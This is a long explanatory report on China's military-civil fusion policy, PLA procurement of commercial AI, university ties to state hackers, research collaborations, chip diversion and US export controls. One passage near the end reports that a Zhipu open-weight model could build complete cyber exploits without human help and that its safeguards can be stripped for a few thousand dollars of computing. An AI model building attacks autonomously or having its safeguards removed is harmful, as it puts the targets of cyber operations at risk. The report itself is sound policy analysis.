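# China's military-civil fusion and the transfer of AI to its military

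## What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion (MCF, in Chinese *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of integrating China's civilian and defence economies so that they share technology, talent, facilities and capital. It covers infrastructure, logistics, big data and preparations for wartime mobilization as well as weapons research. The policy matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for future wars, and much of the country's AI comes from commercial companies that developed outside the arms industry.

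### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

The idea behind military-civil fusion is much older than the name. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy that English-language writers call civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how Deng's government encouraged the state-owned enterprises (SOEs) that made China's weapons to also produce civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The government hoped this would help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Analysts call this flow from military to civilian spin-off. The opposite, spin-on, in which the military adopts civilian technology, now draws most of the attention.

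Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, introduced new wording in 2007 when he urged the country to pursue "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics". Few people in the United States paid attention, according to *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024).

Xi Jinping elevated the policy in March 2015, when he called for deep implementation of an "MCF development strategy". In January 2017, the Party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development with Xi as its director. Every province also got its own commission. In October 2017, the Party wrote MCF into its Charter. MCF is one of seven national development strategies added to the Charter since 1992, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). A formal strategy outline followed in 2018, but the government has never published it in full.

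### The problem behind the policy

For decades the PLA bought its weapons from a few large state-owned enterprises that held state-sanctioned monopolies and had little reason to improve. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai describe the result in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Senior officers kept buying from these enterprises, in some cases out of familiarity or graft, even where private firms may have offered something better. Private firms could usually earn more from commercial customers. Chinese scholars estimated in 2010 that less than 1 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work.

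This arrangement became a greater disadvantage as commercial companies overtook states in developing new technology. A military that deals only with its traditional suppliers can still get ships and missiles, but it will have more trouble getting good software.

Kania and Laskai conclude that American officials have often misread the policy's prominence. They see Xi's repeated calls for fusion as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled, and so of weakness in the Chinese system. They also point out that Chinese experts regard the United States as the most "fused" country, and use the same Chinese phrase for the American arrangements that produced the integrated circuit and GPS. Their explanation of why the policy exists seems right, but it leaves open how much the reforms have achieved since.

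### The instruments

In practice, MCF is mostly an effort to make defence work easier and more attractive for outsiders. The fullest inventory is in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission.

Some of the early changes were to procurement. In 2015 the PLA's Equipment Development Department opened a website that publishes the military's requirements and invites bids, so that companies without connections in the defence industry could at least find out what the PLA wanted to buy. In 2017 the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, set up a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen to find commercial technology and put it to military use quickly. It was probably modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The group has since opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and its projects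 have included drone swarms.

A company that wants to bid on sensitive work also needs licences, which could cost as much as 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take several years to obtain. The government later cut the number of certificates from four to three. About 1,000 private firms held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar permit for equipment manufacturers in 2018. These are different documents, so the figures can't be used to calculate growth. As of 2021, companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

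Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds for MCF created since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. The funds may hold less than that, because most Chinese government funds have to raise about two-thirds of their capital from non-government sources, and officials often announce the sum they hope to reach. Some of the money may also go directly back to the state-owned arms makers.

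Military and civilian researchers work together in joint laboratories. In 2016, for example, the PLA Naval Engineering University founded a laboratory for undersea optical networks with two cable manufacturers and a civilian university. Local governments have built industrial zones around local strengths, such as deep-sea technology in Hainan. Tianjin's government worked with the PLA's Academy of Military Science to set up an AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center next to the city's supercomputing centre. In Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, an MCF industry alliance has grown to about 600 members. The PLA also runs competitions open to private firms, including an annual contest for unmanned ground vehicles that began in 2016.

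Several ministries, military departments and provincial offices share responsibility for MCF, and Kania found it hard to tell how well they coordinate. Local officials have an incentive to put the MCF label on projects that have little to do with it. Counts of zones, funds and alliances are therefore a poor guide to how much technology is transferred.

### Whether companies must take part

In January 2020, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, that Chinese companies and researchers must, "under penalty of law, share technology with the Chinese military." Vice President Mike Pence had made much the same claim a few months earlier, and said it also applied to foreign companies operating in China. If they were right, the instruments described above would hardly matter, because the PLA could demand whatever it wanted.

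Commentators who defend this reading usually cite the National Intelligence Law, the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. These laws do impose broad duties. Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015, for instance, requires citizens, enterprises and other organisations to safeguard national security, which the Party takes to include scientific and technological security. An official who wanted a company's help could interpret such language very broadly.

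Kania and Laskai accept that the language is elastic but deny that it makes MCF compulsory. They found no statute that requires companies to participate or to hand over technology. The investor Peter Thiel had claimed that an amendment to China's constitution requires all research to be shared with the PLA. He appears to have meant the 2017 change to the Party Charter, which binds only Party members and merely lists MCF among the strategies they should carry out. China's legislature put a law on MCF on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but in 2023 Kania reported that the effort still appeared to have stalled. Chinese experts complain that the policy lacks a legal footing.

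The absence of a law is only part of Kania and Laskai's case. They accept that the Party does not need a law to pressure the owner of a technology it badly wants, since the owner has no independent court to turn to. But they doubt that coercion can work as a routine method. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and an official can seize an invention more easily than order a company to collaborate well for ten years. Companies also resist and delay. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first resisted and then delivered the data as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring programme.

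The State Department's warning has force for a foreign company deciding whether to share a sensitive system with a Chinese partner, because even the possibility of a demand matters. But the legal reading is a poor account of how the PLA ordinarily obtains technology, and incentives explain it better. Chinese experts put the share of private high-tech firms doing defence work at only 2 per cent in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with an enforced duty on everyone.

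Civilian technology can also reach the military without pressure on the company or reward for it. Armed versions of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree have appeared in military settings. Unitree maintains that it is a civilian company and that third parties modified the robots. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepts that this is more or less true, and argues that the Party brought the military to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. When a product is on open sale, the military may be able to get it without compelling the company.

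### Why AI fits

AI is close to an ideal case for the policy because commercial firms lead its development and it is unusually dual-use. A program that recognises objects in photographs, for example, can also look for targets. The PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has sponsored a contest in AI image recognition, work that Kania thinks could help automate targeting. In 2020, the Equipment Development Department ran a contest in which teams used a wargame to develop algorithms for joint operations.

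The PLA calls its goal *intelligentization*, meaning modernization through AI and autonomous systems. Xi has pressed the PLA to speed it up. According to the U.S. State Department's 2020 web page *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, the Party expects AI to transform warfare and thinks that the first country to put it to military use will dominate. Intelligentization requires many ordinary technologies as well as striking ones. The AI-related purchases that McFaul and colleagues examined include language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and data-processing tools.

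Traditional arms makers can supply some of what the military needs for AI. But the data, software and engineers are spread across the commercial economy, so the government's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 named AI among the fields for joint military and civilian work. Some militia units have also sought to recruit AI technicians.

### Fusion at home and acquisition abroad

In debates about AI, "technology transfer" and "proliferation" refer to militarily useful AI reaching a rival's forces through purchase, research, copying or theft. Much of this is legal. For example, a Chinese laboratory may buy a chip on the open market, read a published paper or download a publicly released model.

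Military-civil fusion (MCF) is mainly a reform of relations between Chinese institutions, but American policy has often equated it with acquiring foreign technology. The State Department describes MCF as a strategy that the Chinese Communist Party carries out partly by "acquiring and diverting" the world's most advanced technologies, "including through theft". President Trump's May 2020 proclamation restricting visas for some Chinese students and researchers defined MCF entirely as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. Kania and Laskai call that definition "largely divorced" from the core of the Chinese policy.

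The American view has some logic. Foreign technology often reaches the PLA through a Chinese university or company that obtains it and then passes it on. MCF aims to make that transfer easier, so the more it succeeds, the less a foreign supplier can rely on a partner's civilian status. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, added in *The PRC's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy Is a Global Security Threat* that all governments want good technology for their armed forces, but that China is unusually coercive in pursuing it.

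Still, either step can happen without the other. A spy who steals a design and delivers it to a military institute doesn't need MCF. A Shenzhen start-up that sells the PLA drone software written by its own engineers has taken nothing from abroad. The remedies also differ. Export controls and visa rules act on the first step. Foreign governments have much less power over the second, though Kania and Laskai think they could still influence Chinese companies that care about their business overseas.

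### A term that Beijing now avoids

Recent Chinese documents mention MCF much less than those from 2017. Tai Ming Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), writes in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power* (2023) that the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism grew. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in *The Diplomat*, traces the term's disappearance. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and the five-year plan outlines issued in 2021 and March 2026 left it out.

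The policy itself has continued. The 2021 plan dropped the phrase but promised to deepen "military-civil" collaboration in science and technology. The Party kept MCF in its charter when revising it in 2022, and provincial MCF offices were still operating in 2025. In Qingdao, a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF", founded with the PLA Navy's submarine academy, adopted a blander name and continued its research. *The Staged Death* treats these changes in wording as deliberate concealment. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear but agree that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have not changed.

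In a November 2025 report for IGCC, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung describes "national strategic integration" (in full, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities") as the new approach to joining the civilian and military systems, and as "bigger, bolder, and broader" than MCF. The approach aims to pool strategic resources across the military, the central and provincial governments, and state and private companies. In March 2023, Xi told military delegates that its priorities were a stronger defence industry and supply chains, larger strategic reserves, closer coordination of economic and defence planning, and support for the PLA's 2027 modernization goals. Cheung adds that very little is public about how the approach works.

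The new phrase probably hasn't simply replaced MCF. Xi used a version of it in October 2017, at the height of the MCF campaign, and Kania treats it as the name of the goal MCF was always meant to reach. The institutions overlap too. According to Cheung, three bodies now divide the work: a group under the Central Military Commission handles defence technology, the MCF commission handles dual-use matters, and a Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, handles strategic civilian science, including AI. The newest commission's published duties include coordinating "military-civil S&T fusion development".

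## How Chinese companies and universities supply the military and state hackers

PLA units publish procurement notices for much of the AI they buy, and companies and universities respond. Researchers in the United States have collected these notices in bulk. The notices are the best public evidence of which civilian organisations supply the PLA with AI, though they leave out the most secret work.

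### From a request to an award

A purchase usually starts when a military unit publishes a requirement, an inquiry or a call for bids. Suppliers submit offers, and the buyer then publishes an award notice that names the winner, usually gives the price and lists up to three of the bidders. The buyer can also award a contract to one supplier without competition. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET study, covers 66,207 records published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. It counts 17,239 awards made through bidding and 3,847 made to a single source.

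The PLA's procurement requests are evidence of what it thinks it lacks, and its contract awards are evidence of whom it pays, but neither is evidence that a product works. In 2020, for example, the PLA's Ground Force awarded 4Paradigm, one of China's largest suppliers of business AI, a contract for a "battalion and company command decision-making model" and software for teaming soldiers with machines. We don't know whether any battalion has used the model.

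The PLA classed about a quarter of the records from 2020 as confidential or secret, and outsiders can see little more than their titles. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's biggest programmes are probably either classified or missing from the collection.

### A baseline from 2020

The 2020 records include 18,354 public awards for equipment, including toilet seats, ball bearings and combat drones. Fedasiuk and colleagues looked for AI contracts by searching the titles for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and got 523 results. They read these and removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. Among awards by the PLA's five service branches, the share was 5 per cent.

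About a third of the 343 contracts were for autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance. Only 15 were for command and control and 14 for automatic target recognition, though secrecy may partly explain these low numbers.

The study identified 273 suppliers, none of which won more than four contracts. Of these, 166 were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital. Only 108 suppliers, or 40 per cent, were both private and founded since 2010, which contradicts the claim in the study's summary that most were private technology companies founded after 2010. Just 8 per cent of the 273 were named on the US export-control and sanctions lists that the study checked.

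The buyers were much more concentrated. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, placed 82 of the 343 orders, more than any branch of the armed forces. So the private companies in these records often sold to state-owned arms makers, which may build the companies' products into larger systems.

The study's best-known estimate is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The calculation starts with China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion. Equipment took about 41 per cent of the budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, and the same share in 2021 would be roughly $86 billion. If AI's share of equipment spending equals its share of public contracts, 1.9 per cent, the PLA spends just over $1.6 billion on it.

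The last step is the weak one, because 1.9 per cent is a share of contracts, not of money. The AI contracts with a published price averaged only $240,000 and totalled about $49 million over the eight months. If other equipment contracts tend to be larger, the estimate is too high. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat $1.6 billion as a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and some AI spending is counted as research, not equipment. These possible errors pull in opposite directions, so the estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

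### Many small suppliers, a few large ones

The later CSET study by McFaul and colleagues covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, and sorts them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

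Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. By value, the order changes:

| Group | Repeat winners | Recorded value | Share of the three groups' value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

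Small firms won many contracts, but the typical contract was small, and state-owned companies took most of the money. The 764 contracts can therefore be cited as evidence that China's arms industry has opened up, and the 26 per cent as evidence that it hasn't, although both figures are correct.

The nontraditional vendors' 26 per cent share covers only suppliers that won more than once. The full set of notices records $535.5 million in awards, of which the three groups in the table account for $387.1 million. The remaining $148 million or so went to suppliers that won once, which the study did not classify. Nontraditional vendors' share of all recorded value would be 19 per cent if none of these suppliers were nontraditional, and 47 per cent if all of them were. More than a quarter of the notices give no price.

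The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System" and another for a decision-support system. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm that helped build surveillance systems for the Chinese government. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. iFlytek later gave up its shares in the subsidiary, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. iFlytek Digital counts as nontraditional because it reports no state parent, though McFaul and colleagues accept that many firms in this group almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

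Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is closer to what the policy's designers intended. It sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Two provincial-level governments invested in the company, and its founder had been a deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute, which suggests that new suppliers don't always bring in people from outside the state sector.

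The leading university suppliers were those with the oldest military ties. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 contracts. It is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of public universities that have long worked closely with the arms industry and that together won 114 contracts. One of Northwestern's contracts, worth almost $700,000, was for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Another, worth about $167,000, was for a system in which humans and machines share decisions. Both were orders for specific military products rather than open-ended research.

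Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University, seven for Tsinghua University and five for East China Normal University. One of East China Normal's contracts was for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings. An Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defence links rates East China Normal as low risk, so a foreign university relying on that rating would have missed these contracts.

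The difference between the two studies' totals, 343 and 2,857, doesn't show how much the PLA's AI purchases grew, because the first study covers eight months and the second covers two years. The second also used a far longer list of keywords, used a language model to help with sorting, and counted data processing and virtual reality as AI-related. The studies define private ownership differently too: the first checked ownership records, while the second relied on what companies report about themselves and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents.

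It is safer to compare figures within the later study, which found 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent. (The study gives 16 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.) The recorded value rose by 12.5 per cent. The PLA's public buying of AI was therefore growing, but not explosively. The notices don't show whether military-civil fusion brought in these suppliers.

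### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

Much of what the PLA wants is software to combine information from many sensors and help officers decide what to do with it. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA sees such tools as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Many other requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, such as using AI to pick out a vessel's sound from sonar data. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to the American advantage in undersea warfare, which would matter in a war over Taiwan.

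Some units requested tools for deception. One wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and could then replace faces and generate false scenes. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also asked for software to detect deepfakes.

Much of the list is more mundane. The PLA wanted weather forecasts for ships, translation of Ukrainian documents, cameras for the gates of its bases, and a way to check phones, possibly those of its own soldiers, for signs of gambling.

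Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues think this suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. They also think the requests are so explicit because the PLA wants to reach companies that have never worked with it. The PLA opened a bidding website in 2015 with the same aim.

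The study doesn't establish whether any of these requests led to a working system. Outsiders can't easily check its interpretations of the requests, because the requests are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual documents on the grounds that they are sensitive. The number of requests can't be compared with the 2,857 awards to calculate a success rate, since the two studies count different kinds of document.

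### Commercial models on military networks

Both procurement studies stop at the end of 2024, just before Chinese language models became widely popular abroad. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, both of the US House of Representatives, published a joint report with newer evidence. Their seven-month investigation dealt mainly with American companies that use Chinese models, but the committees also examined Chinese military purchasing records. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), a news agency's account, gives the details.

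In the earliest notice, from October 2024, the PLA asked for GLM models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax for a project to develop software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access. On 2 July it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors. On 10 July it specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which military hackers can practise.

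The PLA can do this because the models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the numerical values the models learned in training, and anyone can download them. A military unit or its contractor can install a model on an isolated network and adapt it there. The developer doesn't have to sign a contract and may never find out. Unitree's robots reached military settings the same way, except that copying a model costs almost nothing. A count of the PLA's suppliers will therefore miss some of the companies whose technology it uses, and a company's name in a notice doesn't prove that the company cooperated.

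The committees suggest that Zhipu may have had closer contact. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which the committees understand to handle electronic spying and cyber espionage, visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but they don't say what the visitors discussed. The visits are a reason to examine Zhipu more closely, but they aren't yet evidence that the company has supplied anything.

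John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a stronger claim in a letter the committee released, describing DeepSeek as "now integrated into" PLA systems. The notices show that several parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek and planned equipment around it. They don't show how far the installation has gone, and the committees did not identify a live military operation that had used it.

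### Universities and state hackers

There is less public evidence on state hackers than on the PLA's suppliers, and much of it concerns universities. The main study is Dakota Cary's *Academics, AI, and APTs* (CSET, March 2021). An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group, usually tied to a state, that stays inside its targets' networks for long periods.

Cary identified six universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, Xidian and Zhejiang, that had worked with China's state-sponsored hacking teams and were now doing research on machine learning and cybersecurity. Over the previous decade, China's security services had repeatedly asked selected academics to research hacking techniques, and in some cases to run operations themselves. Working with academics appeals to the security services because it lets them act quickly. A flaw in a program is most valuable to a hacker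 while nobody else knows about it, so a government gains if the researcher who finds it is in close touch with the people who will exploit it.

Most of the papers from these universities were about defence. They used machine learning to spot unusual activity on a network, classify malicious software or analyse behaviour. At least one known state-backed hacker was working on spotting unusual network activity. The more offensive papers were about finding and exploiting flaws in software, which also helps defenders, who must find a flaw before fixing it. Two of the universities also studied how to attack and defend AI systems.

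Such papers prove little on their own, because computer scientists in many countries publish similar work. These six universities stand out because of their history and some continuing contact with the security services. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, the director of an institute for offensive and defensive cyber research published an analysis of machine learning in a periodical of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Zhejiang taught students to attack and defend AI systems and offered classes on writing intelligence reports.

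Cary did not document a case in which machine-learning research from one of the six universities ended up in a hacking operation. He argues that if research passes from these laboratories to hacking teams as it did before, the papers indicate what the teams will be able to do. That inference is reasonable because the people and institutions are partly the same, but it would be wrong to treat every defensive paper from Xidian as preparation for an attack.

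Later evidence strengthens parts of Cary's argument. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 15 contracts in 2023 and 2024 show that one of the six universities sells AI directly to the PLA, including research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for a platform to simulate social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up secrets, and for a system to trace intruders back to their source. The 2026 notice for the cyber range is more direct evidence, since it is a request for AI that can attack. There is still no evidence that a university's research was used in a particular intrusion, which is the step missing from Cary's argument.

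Commercial AI has also changed what state hackers need from universities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, and anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Cary's 2021 judgment that AI would almost certainly not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace now looks dated. A hacking team that once needed a professor's help to apply machine learning can now download much of that ability. The universities may still matter for training hackers and finding flaws that the models miss.

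## How foreign research and technology reach the military, and the controls on them

The companies and universities that supply the PLA with AI also use joint research with foreign scientists, computer chips designed in the United States, and models that foreign companies have published. A government can block shipments of chips, but it has much less control over what researchers tell each other and almost none over models that anyone can download.

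### Research with foreign universities

A military laboratory can read any published paper, but its staff gain more by co-authoring one. Co-authors learn which approaches failed, see results months before publication, often share code and data, and may send students to train in each other's laboratories. Little of this is publicly recorded, so researchers usually count joint papers as a proxy.

In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, a study for the American non-profit Center for Research Security & Integrity, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) counted US research collaborations with Chinese defence laboratories. They listed more than 200 Chinese laboratories known or suspected to do defence work, then searched for papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 with at least one author at such a laboratory and one at a US institution. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors,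 because the US and Chinese researchers on those may never have dealt with each other. They also excluded laboratories unless they judged that China's government had officially designated them for defence. That left 45 laboratories and 1,793 papers, of which 313 acknowledged US federal funding.

The count depends heavily on the definition. Stoff had earlier counted American papers co-written with any Chinese institution that belonged to the military or supported defence research, and found about 27,000 over roughly the same period, 15 times as many.

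The study's headline figure is $943.5 million in federal funding, nearly 72 per cent of it from the National Science Foundation. This is the full value of the grants that the papers acknowledged, or about $3 million per paper. Stoff and colleagues consider the total an undercount, because some papers don't disclose their funding and some grants have no public figures. They may be right that some grants are missing, but the total still probably far exceeds what the agencies spent on the joint work, because a grant often supports many papers, including some with no Chinese co-author.

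Much of that work had little to do with AI. Three laboratories that specialise in metals and welding, largely for aerospace, account for a third of the papers. The other fields in the sample include AI, radar and directed-energy systems.

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 study by the research firm Strategy Risks, examines two state-backed AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The two have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, according to the Human Rights Foundation, a partner in the study (*HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs*, 2025). The work included infrared detection, tracking several objects at once, and recognising people by their walk. Fox News reported that both laboratories have ties to CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group.

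The study is mainly about surveillance and human rights, and its link to the PLA is through CETC. It assumes that Chinese law compels every laboratory to share information with the security services, a stronger reading than Kania and Laskai accept.

One objection to both studies is that a joint paper doesn't show that the military used the research. The Chinese author may have learned nothing useful for weapons, and the American author may have learned more. Stoff and colleagues concede that publication data are "a crude measure" of what collaborators do. But they argue that military applications are a primary objective of a designated defence laboratory, so an American partner should assume that the laboratory will look for them. They cite research on car radars whose Chinese participants were also working on ways to jam and deceive radar.

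That reply is persuasive for the 45 laboratories, because their official purpose is known, but less so for the wider group behind the 27,000 papers, where a university may do defence work in one department and none in another.

### Chips designed in America

Probasco and colleagues at CSET found that the PLA sought advanced US-designed semiconductors in its procurement requests and was using language models trained on American processors.

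A military institute can get the chips through resale. A distributor buys them and sells them to a second company, which supplies the institute, and the manufacturer may know only the distributor. Fedasiuk and colleagues found Chinese suppliers in the 2020 records that made a business of obtaining foreign components for arms makers under US sanctions.

Officials can struggle to identify a buyer even when it applies openly. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. The US Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble servers with Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. The empty office doesn't prove that the chips went to the military, but it gives little reason to assume they didn't.

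A Chinese company can also rent computing time in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It can send its data there, train a model and bring the model back to China without the chips entering the country.

The PLA can also benefit when no chips are diverted, by downloading a model that a commercial company trained on lawfully bought chips. A check on the buyer would find nothing wrong, because the buyer was civilian and its application was truthful.

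### Models that anyone can download

Shipment controls depend on an exporter sending something to a buyer across a border. Published model weights have no particular buyer, and copies can spread around the world within hours. American export rules also generally exempt information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed a control on some unpublished model weights, but not on published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

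The best-known military case involves Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to prevent it. The researchers' paper on ChatBIT shows that they could adapt Llama, but not that any military unit relied on the tool.

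Llama now matters less to the PLA. The notices from 2026 name Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so a ban on publishing the weights of American models would deny the PLA much less than it would have in 2023.

China is considering export controls of its own. In October 2026, its government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for sensitive settings such as national defence, and could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max exceed. The draft covers only exports, so the PLA could keep using these models.

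### What triggers each control

American controls differ mostly in what sets them off:

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The buyer's name is on the list | The exporter needs a licence |
| Military end-user rule | The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer is military or supports the military | The exporter needs a licence for specified goods |
| Chip rules, from October 2022 | The chip's performance and the destination country | The exporter needs a licence for any buyer in China |
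| Section 1260H list | The Pentagon identifies a Chinese military company, which can include a contributor to MCF | The Pentagon may not contract with the company |
| Visa proclamation, 2020 | A graduate student or researcher has ties to an institution that supports MCF | The United States can refuse entry |
| Research-security rules, from 2021 | A scientist applies for federal research money | The scientist must disclose foreign ties |

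List-based controls work only against companies that the government has identified. Of the 273 AI suppliers in CSET's 2020 records, 8 per cent were on the US lists that the study checked. The military end-user rule could in principle cover the rest, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and a small software firm has no reason to publicise its PLA contracts.

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is part of the American argument for export controls. If any civilian company might supply the PLA, officials can't rely on a buyer's civilian status, and the simplest answer is to control exports of the item to all of China. Kania and Laskai's paper for CNAS describes how the first Trump administration used MCF to justify a broad range of policies.

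The figure of 250 may make the lists look weaker than they are, because it counts a tiny supplier and a giant arms maker equally. Among repeat winners, state-owned companies took most of the money, and the government can easily identify the largest of them. A list may therefore cover a much larger share of the PLA's spending than of its suppliers.

The controls also leave a gap for subsidiaries, because a company that the Entity List doesn't name can often buy what its listed parent can't. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as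 BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

Legally, the Section 1260H list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through others. A listing can also put off investors. The list doesn't prohibit exports, though news reports often call it a blacklist. The Pentagon updated it on 8 June 2026, and *Military-civil fusion*, a commentary page from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the update a warning shot at both Beijing and Wall Street.

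The research rules are looser still. They rely largely on disclosure, and an American scientist who discloses a partnership with a Chinese defence laboratory can usually continue it. Disclosure also works only if the scientist knows who the partner is. Only two of the 45 laboratories in Stoff and colleagues' study used the word "defence" in any English version of their names. Stoff and colleagues support the SAFE Research Act, a bill that would deny federal science funding to people and institutions that work with specified foreign organisations. Congress had not passed it when their study appeared in February 2026.

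### Chip sales in 2026

Washington has repeatedly changed what Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. It reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case.

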